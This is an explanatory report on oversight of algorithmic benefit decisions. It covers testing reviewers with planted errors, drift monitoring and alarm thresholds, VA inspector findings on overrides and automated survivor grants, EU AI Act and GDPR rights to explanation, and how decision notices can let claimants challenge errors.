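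### Measuring what reviewers catch

Green wants agencies to produce evidence that their form of human oversight works, and to obtain public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. A benefits office can get some of that evidence by planting known errors among its reviewers' normal work:

1. Experienced staff pick 200 past claims that the model flagged wrongly, and confirm the right answers with evidence from outside the files.
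2. The office changes the names and dates, and adds the claims to the normal queue over several weeks. Reviewers know that tests take place, but not which claims are tests.
3. The software blocks any action on these claims, so that nobody receives a letter or loses a payment.
4. The office counts how many of the 200 flags the reviewers clear.

If they clear 140, the estimate is 70%, with a 95% interval of:

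0.7 ± 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.7 ± 0.064, or about 64% to 76%

With 4,900 wrongful flags a year, this means about 1,160 to 1,780 eligible people would still lose their payments. The interval assumes the 200 results are independent, so the real uncertainty is larger if a few reviewers handle most of the test claims. The test also gives only a rough estimate for each reviewer. A reviewer who clears 14 out of 20 also has an estimated rate of 70%, but the same formula gives an interval of 50% to 90%.

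The planted errors have to resemble real ones. If the office plants only arithmetic mistakes, it won't learn whether reviewers notice records that belong to someone other than the claimant. Where reviewers would normally phone an employer, the office needs to prepare the employer's reply, or the test will measure only what reviewers can find in the file. The office should also plant correct flags, because a reviewer who cleared every flag would catch every planted error. If reviewers wrongly cleared 10% of the correct flags, 160 more ineligible claimants a year would keep their payments.

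If errors are normally rare, planting many of them makes reviewers more alert, so they catch a larger share of errors in the test than they would in normal work. An office that tests reviewers on unflagged claims should therefore spread the planted errors over a long period.

### Designing the reviewer's job

Asking people to decide before they see the system's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. But the order may matter less in some settings. In a randomised trial of medical diagnosis described in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs. Neither arrangement was clearly better than the AI alone.

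At the benefits office, hiding the flag wouldn't be enough, because reviewers know that only flagged claims reach them. To hide which claims were flagged, the office would have to mix in many unflagged ones, and adding an equal number would double the workload. It takes less work to give the reviewer a specific question without a verdict, such as "Does this pay record belong to this claimant?" She records her answer and the evidence for it before the screen displays the score. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) notes that oversight also depends on the referral thresholds, which determine which outputs reach reviewers.

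The reviewer also needs the original documents and a way to contact the claimant. An explanation of the score is a poor substitute for these. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. The meta-analyses are mixed. The 2024 one found no significant benefit from explanations, while the 2026 one found larger gains over people alone. *Trusting the Tool* suggests the results may differ because explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task from scratch. An explanation such as "income above the limit" is hard to check by itself, but a reviewer with the payslip can compare its name and national insurance number with those on the claim in a few seconds.

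A reviewer who spends 45 minutes on each check can handle eight flags a day, and the office should set that as the limit. When more flags arrive than reviewers can check, payments should continue while the claims wait. If unreviewed flags became suspensions after a deadline, the office would in effect return to automatic suspension for the claims it was too busy to check.

Reviewers also need the authority to clear a flag without a manager's approval, and targets that don't penalise them for doing so. Upholding a flag should take as much work as clearing it, and both should require a written reason. Reviewers should know that only one flag in four is right, because someone who expects most flags to be right will read an ambiguous file as confirmation. If an office doesn't give its reviewers the time, evidence or authority they need, it can't fairly blame them for the errors they miss.

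### Overrides can be wrong too

People with the authority to override a system make errors of their own, and the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has measured them. Its staff rate veterans' disabilities with software that applies fixed rules rather than a learned model. The software displays warnings and calculates ratings, and staff can override both if they give a reason. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) examined a sample of 244 overrides and estimated that staff made 50,800 overrides between April and September 2024.

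All the problems it found involved two kinds of warning. One appears when staff schedule a medical re-examination that the regulations restrict, and the other when they rate the same symptoms twice, known as pyramiding. Staff overrode these warnings an estimated 26,600 times, and about 9,900 (37%) of those overrides were faulty. About 5,200 were wrong, and the other 4,700 were right but staff hadn't given a valid reason. The 5,200 wrong overrides were about a tenth of overrides across all warnings, so forbidding overrides would have left many more mistakes in place than it prevented.

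In one case, a veteran's rating should have dropped from 100% to 10% after six months. A staff member overrode a warning, ordered a re-examination and kept the rating at 100%, which led to an overpayment of about $16,000 and an unnecessary examination costing about $490. Veterans have little reason to complain about errors in their favor, so the department has to look for these errors itself.

The Veterans Benefits Administration, the part of the department that pays benefits, had stopped reviewing overrides. It had given its quality teams that job in January 2018, but it had difficulty producing lists of overrides, and those it looked at seemed "mostly correct". It dropped the review procedure in February 2019 and removed the duty altogether in July 2020. Some staff told the inspectors that, without feedback, they had assumed their overrides were accurate. No published guidance explained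 what counted as a valid reason for an override, and one regional office had more than 15,000 overrides waiting for review.

The other three kinds of override look better, but the evidence is limited. The inspectors judged that all 46 in their sample were correct and concluded that the 24,100 they represent were warranted. By the rule of three, if the 46 were a simple random sample, up to about 6% of the 24,100 could still be wrong. The Administration later studied one of these types, changes to calculated disability ratings, and found only about 64% accurate. The inspectors had judged that all 24 they sampled of this type were correct, which would be extremely unlikely if the true rate were 64%. The two reviews probably covered different cases or applied different standards, which is another reason to define a valid override before counting them.

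The Administration accepted all five of the inspectors' recommendations. It plans to define what counts as a valid reason, restart quality reviews with feedback to individual staff, and monitor whether those reviews work. It aims to finish a new reporting system for overrides by the end of December 2026.

A benefits office that uses a learned model should do the same, but it will find overrides harder to judge. VA inspectors could check an override against a written regulation, whereas whether a reviewer was right to clear a flag may depend on facts that come out only later. The office should also review a sample of the flags that staff upheld, because if it checks only overrides, staff will learn that it is safer to agree with the model.

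### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act deals with human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

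- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

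The article contains no minimum catch rate, caseload limit or requirement to test reviewers with known errors. Its reliance on awareness to counter automation bias is also weak, because Dratsch's results give little reason to think awareness alone would protect people from a convincing wrong suggestion. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the Act concentrates on providers and so doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. The deployer controls much of that context, including how many cases each reviewer handles. Article 26 does require deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

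None of these duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, according to *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. An EU benefits office that already uses a model and doesn't significantly change its design therefore has until August 2030.

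## Monitoring a system in use

Reviewers deal with one claim at a time, so they may not notice a fault that affects many claims. Suppose a payroll company that pays about 2% of the benefits office's claimants starts sending their earnings in pence instead of pounds. The model reads £1,500 a month as £150,000 and flags all of these claimants. The share of eligible claimants it flags rises from 5% to 7%, which adds about 38 wrongful flags a week.

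Software does not crash when an input changes from pounds to pence, because a sum in pence is still a valid number. In their 2026 review of monitoring, Naveed and colleagues warn that a system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its predictions get worse. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2021), which describes Amazon's monitoring service for learned models, reports that changes of scale, such as from kilograms to grams, are common in industry and that such faults often go unnoticed.

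To notice errors, the office has to check incoming data, watch the model's outputs, estimate its accuracy, set limits that trigger an alarm, and decide in advance who will respond.

### Correct answers that arrive late or never

The most direct way to monitor a model is to compare its predictions with the correct answers. In Amazon's service, customers attach an identifier to each case, and the software uses it to match the prediction with the correct answer once the answer arrives. At the benefits office an enquiry takes weeks, so the accuracy figures available in June cover predictions the model made in April.

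Some decisions can never be checked. If a bank refuses a loan, for example, it can't find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. If the bank lends to 800 of 1,000 applicants and 40 of those borrowers fail to repay, its records can show only that it was right about between 76% of the applicants, if all 200 it refused would have repaid, and 96%, if none would have.

The bank could lend to a random 20 of the 200 refused applicants. If 8 of the 20 fail to repay, the best estimate for all 200 is 40%, but the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 64%. The bank would have to repeat this for months to get a useful figure, and it would lose money on some of the loans. A benefits office can get this kind of information more cheaply because it can investigate a claim while it keeps paying.

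Acting on a prediction can change the outcome. If a hospital model predicts that a patient will deteriorate and staff treat her in time, she recovers and the prediction looks like a false alarm.

### Checking incoming data and outputs

A simple rule to hold back any record with monthly pay above £20,000 would let the office catch the pence fault on the first day, before the model scores any of the payroll company's file. Other rules can check that a file has the expected columns and recent dates.

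Rules catch only the faults that someone anticipated, so the office should also track summary figures over time. *AlerTiger* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes how LinkedIn does this. Every day, its system calculates the average, spread and percentiles of each input and of the model's scores, and the share of values that are missing or zero. A second model forecasts each figure from the previous 28 days and the day of the week, and the system looks for values outside the expected range. For newer models, the forecast uses 14 days, so the system cannot monitor a model until it has that much history.

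The outputs to watch at the benefits office include the number of flags, the spread of scores and the share of flags that reviewers clear. A total can hide a serious problem, as it did with HMRC's accidental five-year search. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, point out that failures often affect a small part of the data and don't show up in overall figures. The pence fault raises the office's weekly flags by less than a third, but if the office counts flags by payroll company, the count for the affected company rises from two or three a week to about 40.

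### Changed data and falling accuracy

A change in the incoming data doesn't always make a model less accurate, and a model can become less accurate without any such change. Leest and colleagues separate three kinds of drift. Write X for the facts about a claim, Ŷ for the model's prediction and Y for the correct answer:

- feature drift: the distribution of X changes
- prediction drift: the distribution of Ŷ changes
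- concept drift: the distribution of Y for a given X changes

If a factory closes, the office receives more claims from people who have just lost their jobs. This is feature drift, and it does no harm if the model handles such claims well. Suppose instead that the government lowers the savings limit for the benefit from £16,000 to £10,000. The next week's claims look the same as before and get the same scores, but a claimant with £12,000 in savings is no longer eligible, and the model doesn't flag her. This is concept drift, and no test of the incoming data can detect it.

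Fraud can produce the same effect more gradually, as fraudsters learn what a model looks for. Yet only two of the 94 sources Naveed and colleagues reviewed report monitoring concept drift, probably because detecting it requires correct answers to compare with the model's outputs.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common test for feature drift, finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40% of last year's claimants earned under £1,000 a month and 45% of this week's do, the gap at that point is 5 percentage points. The test then calculates how likely chance alone would be to produce a gap as large as the largest one found. With about 1,900 claims this week and 100,000 last year, a gap above 3.1 points is significant at the 5% level, but comparing two years of 100,000 claims each lowers that threshold to 0.6 points. A large office will therefore get statistically significant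 results from changes that make no practical difference.

The same test would miss the pence fault in its first week. Moving 2% of claimants to the top of the pay scale creates a gap of only 2 points, although it would roughly triple average pay.

The population stability index, which lenders often use, measures the size of a change instead of its significance. It sorts cases into bands and adds up:

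(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

If the share of claims without a pay record rises from 2% to 10%, the index is 0.08 × ln 5 + (−0.08) × ln(0.90/0.98), or about 0.14. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 is small and one above 0.25 is large, but neither cut-off indicates how many more decisions are wrong.

### Estimating accuracy without the answers

The office can use several methods to directly estimate accuracy before the correct answers arrive, but each depends on an assumption that the office can't check from the incoming data alone.

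The simplest method averages the model's own probabilities. If the flagged claims have an average score of 25%, about a quarter of the flags should be right. This assumes that the model is still calibrated, which it isn't during the pence fault. The model gives the affected claimants a probability of, say, 99%. Adding 38 such flags to the usual 125 raises the estimated share of correct flags from 25% to 42%, while the true share falls to 19%.

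A second method reweights old cases to resemble the new ones. Suppose the model made errors on 10% of last year's self-employed claimants and 5% of everyone else. If the self-employed share of claims goes from 4% to 12%, the estimated error rate rises from 5.2% to 5.6%. This assumes that the model is as accurate within each group as it was last year, which would be false if there were a new savings limit. The method also can't estimate the error rate for a kind of claimant missing from the old data.

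A third approach is to check whether several models disagree more than they used to. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* proposes one such algorithm, D3M, which aims to raise an alarm when accuracy falls but not when the data change harmlessly. The paper reports good results on standard benchmarks and a large set of internal medicine records. Like other checks based on disagreement, D3M can miss an error that all the models share, such as reading pence as pounds.

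The office could also use its reviewers' decisions as a stand-in. If reviewers clear 70% of wrongful flags, they would normally clear 53% of all flags, and the pence fault would raise this to 57%. A change that small is hard to detect in one week's flags, and it might only mean that reviewers have become more lenient.

These estimates are still useful because they are available months before the correct answers. But the office should compare them with careful checks on a sample of claims, and stop relying on any estimate that turns out to be wrong.

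### Setting an alarm limit

The benefits office makes about 125 flags a week. If flags arrive independently, the weekly count has a standard deviation of about √125, or 11.2. A common choice is to set the alarm three standard deviations above the average:

125 + 3 × 11.2 ≈ 158

Without any fault, the count would exceed this limit about once in ten years. The pence fault raises the average to about 163 a week, so each week has roughly a 60% chance of an alarm. The chance of at least one alarm within three weeks is about 94%, but by then the fault has produced more than 110 extra wrongful flags.

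Smaller faults can go unnoticed for much longer. If the wrongful flag rate rises from 5% to 5.5%, the average is about 134 flags a week, and the chance of an alarm is only about 2% a week. Over a year, the office would wrongly flag 490 more people. A second limit on each quarter's total helps, because random variation partly cancels out over 13 weeks. The normal quarterly total is 1,625, and the limit is about 1,746. This fault would raise the average total to about 1,748, so the office would have about an even chance of noticing it each quarter.

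Real counts vary more than this calculation assumes. Claims rise and fall with the seasons, and a single late file can delay dozens of flags until the next week. So the office should track flags as a share of claims and work out the normal variation from its own past weeks. If the true standard deviation is 20, the limit must be 185, and most weeks with the pence fault will not trigger an alarm.

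The office will also want to monitor more than one figure, and every figure adds false alarms. With 50 metrics and limits on both sides, it can expect this many by chance:

| Alarm limit | Chance per metric at each check | False alarms a year, weekly checks | False alarms a year, daily checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% significance test | 5% | 130 | About 910 |
| Three standard deviations | 0.27% | 7 | 49 |
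| 5% divided among the 50 metrics | 0.1% | 2.6 | 18 |

If 50 independent metrics are each given a 5% test every week, the chance of at least one false alarm that week is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Staff who receive two or three false alarms a week will soon stop investigating them. The strictest limit in the table avoids this, but it raises the threshold for weekly flags to about 162 and cuts the weekly chance of catching the pence fault from about 60% to about 50%.

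LinkedIn's system reduces alarms based on how much traffic a model handles and how important the affected input is. It then combines related problems into one report for the team that owns the model. A benefits office could similarly reserve same-day alarms for the few figures most closely tied to wrongful suspensions and review the rest monthly.

### Audit samples of suspended and unflagged claims

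To learn the actual error rate, experienced staff need to re-decide a random sample of cases with evidence from outside the files. With the reviewers described earlier, the office suspends 3,070 claims a year, 48% of them wrongly. Suppose that it draws 400 of these suspensions at random and finds that 192 were wrong. The 95% interval is:

0.48 ± 1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52 / 400) = 0.48 ± 0.049, or about 43% to 53%

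That is precise enough to show that the office has a serious problem. It is less useful for measuring improvement, because two such samples have to differ by about 7 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. The office should also restore the 192 people's payments straight away rather than after the audit.

A sample of suspensions reveals nothing about the ineligible claimants whom the model misses. Suppose that people who claim dishonestly learn how to avoid a flag, and the model's catch rate drops from 80% to 40%:

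| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible claims flagged | 1,600 | 800 |
| Eligible claims flagged | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| Average flags a week | 125 | 110 |
| Ineligible claims not flagged | 400 | 1,200 |
| Ineligible claims expected in a sample of 1,000 unflagged ones | 4 | 13 |

A weekly count of 110 is well within the normal range, so it is unlikely to trigger an alarm. The office might notice over several months that fewer flags turn out to be right. But it would see almost the same drop if the number of ineligible claimants had halved, and managers might conclude that the model was deterring fraud.

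The office can answer the question only by checking unflagged claims. If it checks 1,000 of them and treats ten or more ineligible claims as a warning, it has about an 80% chance of noticing the change and about a 1% chance of a false alarm. A sample of 400 would be too small. In a normal year, it would have an 18% chance of containing no ineligible claims, and if it contained two, the true number of missed cases could be anywhere from about 60 to 1,700.

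The office can get more from the same amount of work by sampling more heavily among claims that scored just below the threshold. It must then weight the results, so that a claim with a one in ten chance of selection counts as ten claims. It should also sample some of the lowest-scoring claims, even though nobody expects to find anything there.

### Who acts on an alarm

When an alarm shows that a figure has changed, someone still has to find out why. Leest and colleagues give the example of a website where visits from younger users suddenly drop. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily changed the mix of visitors, in which case the company can wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger users behave, so the model needs retraining. Or a change in the data format may have corrupted the records, so someone has to repair them. The alarm is the same in all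 three cases, so the engineer has to check error logs, marketing plans and market news to tell them apart.

Retraining a model automatically after every alarm is therefore risky. If the benefits office retrained its model on earnings in pence, the model could learn that people with enormous incomes are often eligible, and it would make new errors once the payroll company corrected its files.

Before launch, the office should name a person to receive each alarm, a deputy, and someone with the authority to stop suspensions. Payments should continue while they investigate. They can start by reading 20 of the week's flags, chosen at random. With the pence fault, four or five of the 20 would probably show an absurd income from the same payroll company, and the cause would be obvious within an hour. For less obvious faults, they need a record of recent changes to the model, the data feeds and the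 benefit rules.

Naveed and colleagues found that this part of the work gets the least support. In their review, 31 sources reported difficulty tracing a problem to its cause, more than reported any other challenge, and only a few offered help with it. Another 30 described unclear responsibilities or missing skills. They recommend reviewing the limits whenever the system changes, and testing monitors with past incidents or deliberate faults. The benefits office could convert the amounts in one payroll file to pence in a test copy of its system and check whether an alarm reaches someone who can act on it.

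### Evidence from systems in use

There is little evidence on how well monitoring works in practice. Of the 94 sources in the review, 78 present a monitoring method or tool:

| Evaluation | Sources |
|---|---|
| None, only claims about use in practice | 45 |
| Offline or in a controlled setting | 24 |
| In live production | 9 |

Most of the 45 are vendors' websites. One vendor claims that its product has monitored more than 10 billion predictions, but this figure doesn't measure how many faults the product found. Offline tests are more informative, but they usually involve known failures in a fixed dataset, without the late answers and overlapping faults of a working system.

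Industry teams carried out six of the nine live evaluations, and academics carried out the other three. The review doesn't compare their results and cites only four as examples: a framework for using machine learning in public policy, a data-validation platform called Data Sentinel, classifiers that block harmful uses of a language model, and LinkedIn's AlerTiger. These four monitor such different things that a combined success rate would mean little.

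AlerTiger is the closest of the four to what a benefits office needs. Xu and colleagues report that it had run on most of LinkedIn's production models for over a year and had found several problems, and that fixing them significantly improved business results. This is good evidence that watching inputs and scores can reveal faults that matter. But the researchers work for the company that built the system, and the faults it found don't show how many it missed. LinkedIn also learns quickly whether a user clicked, while a benefits office may wait months to learn whether a claimant was eligible.

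*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model in April 2020 because it was raising spurious alerts. The model, made by the software company Epic, warned staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Covid-19 pandemic had changed the mix of patients, so the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis was different from that in the data used to build the model. This kind of failure is relatively easy to notice because unnecessary alerts interrupt staff. If the pandemic had instead caused the model to miss patients with sepsis, staff would have received fewer alerts, and the hospital would have had to check patients without an alert to discover the problem.

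## Telling people enough to challenge a decision

Monitoring relies mostly on totals and samples, so it can miss an error in a single file, such as a stranger's pay record attached to a claim. The claimant could spot that error in seconds if the office showed her the record.

### A poor notice and a good one

Suppose that the pay record leads a reviewer to decide against her. The office could send this letter:

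> We have reviewed your claim and found that you do not meet the conditions for this benefit. We will suspend your payments from 8 June. You may be able to claim again if your income falls.

Or it could send this one:

> 7 May
>
> We plan to suspend your benefit from 8 June because we think you earn more than the limit. We will pay you as usual until then.
>
> A computer model picked out your claim for checking. Only about one in four of the claims it picks out are ineligible. A member of staff then looked at your file and made this decision.
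>
> She relied on a pay record that we received on 20 April. It shows earnings of £2,400 a month from Northgate Bakery since January, for a person whose national insurance number ends in 27B. The limit is £1,200 a month, under regulation 12.
>
> We accept that you live in this country and that your savings of £3,100 are below the limit. We checked your savings against the bank statement you sent us on 5 February.
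>
> If the pay record is not yours, or if anything else here is wrong or missing, tell us by 7 June by phone, by post or at any of our offices. You do not need a form. Another member of staff will read your reply before we stop any payment. You can ask us for a free copy of your file.

The claimant's own number ends in 64C, so the second letter lets her show that the record belongs to someone else. The office prints only the last three characters to protect that person. From the first letter, she would have to guess which condition she had failed, and she might send proof of her address or savings, which nobody doubts.

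She can see from the facts the office accepts that only her earnings are in dispute. It also helps her to know how much of the decision was automated, because a member of staff may have misread a document, while a model may have relied on a pattern that doesn't apply to her. The first letter mentions making a new claim but doesn't give her a way to object, which implies that the decision is correct.

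Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which sets out recommendations from a workshop of US officials, technologists and lawyers, advises that before agencies launch a system, they use realistic cases to test the ways people can challenge it. The benefits office could put a wrong record in a made-up file, send the decision letter to 40 volunteers playing the claimant, and count how many find the mistake.

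### Advice for next time and grounds for objecting

The last sentence of the poor letter offers recourse, which is advice on how to get a different outcome. Organisations often base this advice on a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change in a person's data that would have changed the outcome: "If you had earned less than £1,200, we would have continued your payments."

Useful advice is about something a person can change, such as her debts or work experience. But to challenge a decision, she may need to know about something she can't change, such as her age or ethnic origin, or about a figure that is wrong. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant whom a bank rejects because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. If the bank's explanation includes that ratio, she can calculate it herself and notice the mistake. If it includes only some other change that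 would also have got her the loan, she learns nothing about the error. Huang and Grote conclude that it is easier and more reliable for the bank to ask her to check her record.

### What three explanation methods can reveal

A claimant might compare an explanation of a model's prediction with her common-sense expectation of how the model should behave. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three methods of producing such explanations and argue that, even if her expectation is correct, a conflict between the two shows only that the model is wrong somewhere among cases like hers.

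Suppose a counterfactual shows that the model flagged a claimant who moved house twice last year, but would not have flagged her if she had moved once. She may think two people this similar should get the same decision. If she is right, the model is wrong about one of the two cases, but not necessarily hers, because perhaps it should flag both.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) creates many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear formula to the scores. The formula's weights show whether each feature raises or lowers the score among similar cases. A weight might show that higher earnings make a claimant look *more* likely to be eligible, which conflicts with common sense. If the formula fits the model closely enough, some of the model's probabilities must then be wrong, but all of its decisions could still be right. For example,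 as earnings rise, the true chance of ineligibility might go from 30% to 32% while the model's estimate falls from 40% to 35%. With a threshold of 20%, the office correctly flags all of these claims.

Anchors looks for a set of conditions under which the model's decision rarely changes. For example, it might find that the model flags 95% of similar claimants who moved twice and have no payslip on file. A claimant might object that having no earnings is reason enough not to flag someone. If she is right, and more than 5% of those claimants had no earnings, the model must have wrongly flagged some of them.

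Most models make errors somewhere, so finding one in a similar case is weak evidence about a particular person's case. But this argument doesn't apply to rules of law. If the regulations make everyone with no earnings and low savings eligible, a claimant who proves both facts is entitled to a reversal whatever the model does in similar cases, and she doesn't need Anchors to show it.

### Evidence that justifies a reversal

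Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify, by the office's own standards, reversing a decision: incorrect data, conflicting predictions from equally good models, and relevant facts that the model ignored.

To challenge a decision based on incorrect data, the claimant has to show that a value is wrong and that the correct one would have changed the decision. She therefore needs "what-if" access, which lets her run the model on values she chooses. The model might give her a 99% chance of being ineligible with the stranger's pay record and a 1% chance without it. The office would struggle to argue that the model may be wrong about the corrected data, because that would cast doubt on the model it uses for everyone.

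Conflicting predictions matter when the data are correct. Suppose that seven of ten equally good models flag her claim and three don't. If her data warrant a flag, three of the models are wrong, and if they don't, seven are. A model picked at random from the ten therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. In general:

chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of (share of models that flag, share that do not)

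This minimum can't exceed 50%, so it can't show by itself that a flag is probably wrong. It is a good reason to review her case, but justifies a reversal only if the office has agreed to give claimants the benefit of the doubt.

Facts that the model did not use can show that a decision is wrong about a person, even if it fits the data the model had. For example, a student whose essay software flags as cheating can produce earlier drafts and a version history. At the benefits office, suppose that 30% of claimants with certain features are ineligible. One of them sends bank statements that an eligible person would be nine times as likely to have as an ineligible person. The odds that she is ineligible fall from 3:7 to 3:63, a probability of about 4.5%, which is well below the office's 20% threshold. In practice, nobody will have measured that "nine times", so she has to argue for it and a member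 of staff has to judge her argument.

Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a proof that decisions using more evidence contain, on average, no more errors than decisions using less. That guarantee about the number of errors holds only with a threshold of 50%. Suppose that 100 claims each have a 10% chance of being ineligible. With a 20% threshold, the office flags none of them and misses 10 ineligible claims. New evidence then establishes that 60 are eligible and the other 40 each have a 25% chance of being ineligible. The office flags those 40, 30 of them wrongly, so its errors rise from 10 to 30. But a 20% threshold implies that a missed case is four times as bad as a wrongful flag, so the total harm falls from 40 to 30. The office is right to consider the extra evidence, even though it can count against claimants as well as for them.

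### When an explanation is enough

Huang and Grote are more optimistic about counterfactuals, partly because they set a lower standard. A person needs only enough evidence to start a review, and an error in a similar case might provide it. Huang and Grote also discuss discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues leave aside as an ethical ground for challenge. If a rejected job applicant learns that he would have got an interview had he been white, with everything else the same, he has evidence about his own application.

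Even so, someone challenging a decision may need other evidence as well as a counterfactual. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs, and an algorithm rejected him because of his results in personality tests. It would have helped him to know that a better result would have got him an interview. He would also have had to show that his illness caused the low score and that it didn't affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to prove the second point, but another applicant with the same score might not have any.

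The organisation also has to provide the right counterfactual, because many can be true at once. An employer that chooses which one to disclose can pick a harmless one, such as "If you had a PhD, you would have got the job." Checking for discrimination means testing combinations of characteristics, because a model might reject a Black woman who would still have failed as a white woman or as a Black man, but would have succeeded as a white man. With two characteristics and one alternative for each, there are three combinations to test, and with five characteristics there are 31.

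Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the system. This is close to the what-if access Freiesleben and colleagues want, although the two papers start from different views of counterfactuals.

Huang and Grote also discuss a broader case for explanation. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that counterfactuals help people contest decisions by identifying the factors that mattered, and Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to speak up for themselves. The example of the vegan patient with a blood disorder supports their view. His diagnosis undermines the prediction of chronic fatigue, but he might never have mentioned it without learning that the model relied on his diet. A notice should therefore include the main reasons for a decision as well as the data, even if the reasons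 alone aren't enough to overturn it.

### Survivor benefits with the findings left out

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) found that notices had omitted this information on a large scale. The Veterans Benefits Administration uses software to grant monthly payments to survivors of veterans whose deaths resulted from their service. The software applies fixed rules instead of a learned model and can grant a claim with no human involvement. Claims it can't grant go to staff.

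By law, the Administration must summarise the evidence it considered, identify its findings in the claimant's favour and explain how to obtain the evidence. For a refusal, it must also identify the conditions that the claimant did not meet. The inspectors examined 160 of an estimated 8,100 automated grants from September 2023 to August 2024:

| Problem | Cases in the sample of 160 | Estimate for all 8,100 |
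|---|---|---|
| Decision did not list the evidence properly | 160 | At least 8,000 |
| Letter left out favourable findings | 145 | At least 7,000 |
| Internal summary sheet had items in the wrong order | 134 | About 6,500 |
| Someone received a wrong payment | 9 | At least 190 |

In all, at least 8,000 had a legal or procedural deficiency in the decision or the letter. The available evidence supported most of the grants, and some deficiencies, such as a summary sheet in the wrong order, were harmless. But leaving out evidence and findings breached legal requirements. Most decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence, often omitting the documents that established who the surviving spouse was. Under the heading "Findings of Facts", letters typically referred survivors to a generic attachment about the law.

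Favourable findings bind future decision-makers unless there was a clear and unmistakable error, so leaving one out of a decision letter can weaken a later challenge. Suppose a widow wins her claim but thinks her payments should have started earlier. If her letter records that she is an eligible spouse and that her husband's death resulted from his service, she only has to argue about the date. Without that record, she may not know that these points are settled, and an official may ask her to prove them again. If the letter also leaves out when the Administration received her application, she may not notice that the start date is wrong. Incorrect start dates were one cause of the wrong payments, which came to at least $2.7 million in overpayments and underpayments.

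An analyst at the Administration had reported the incomplete evidence lists in April 2020, but colleagues closed the report that month without fixing the problem. Later quality checks on automated decisions concentrated on whether the grant was correct and didn't cover favourable findings.

The Administration maintains that its automated decisions comply with the law, arguing that the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings and doesn't specify whether they belong in the decision or the letter. That is a weak defence of letters with no findings at all, and in May 2025 its own staff had agreed with the inspectors about the missing findings. It plans to complete its improvements by 31 October 2026. The inspectors looked only at grants, so their figures don't show how many survivors lost a later challenge because of an omission.

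### Legal rights to reasons

Article 15 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. If a fully automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, they are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The score it sent her indicated very good credit, which seemed inconsistent with the refusal.

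The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to her data, so that she could contest the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, which rules out handing over a complex formula or a detailed account of every step. The Court also suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If Freiesleben and colleagues are right, such a counterfactual would often leave her without grounds for a reversal. They read the GDPR as arguably also covering what-if access and conflicting predictions, which goes further than the Court did.

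The right to an explanation may not apply at a benefits office where reviewers genuinely make the decisions, although claimants could still get their data. A company can't avoid having to give an explanation just by supplying a score for someone else to act on. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court ruled in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

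Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make using an AI system's output. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including decisions about benefits. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

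It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act became generally applicable, and lists Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III among the parts lawmakers postponed. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to be in force already. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed sections, and for uses such as benefits they don't apply until 2 December 2027. A deployer could argue that until then no system legally counts as high-risk, so a claimant can't yet be sure of getting an explanation under Article 86.

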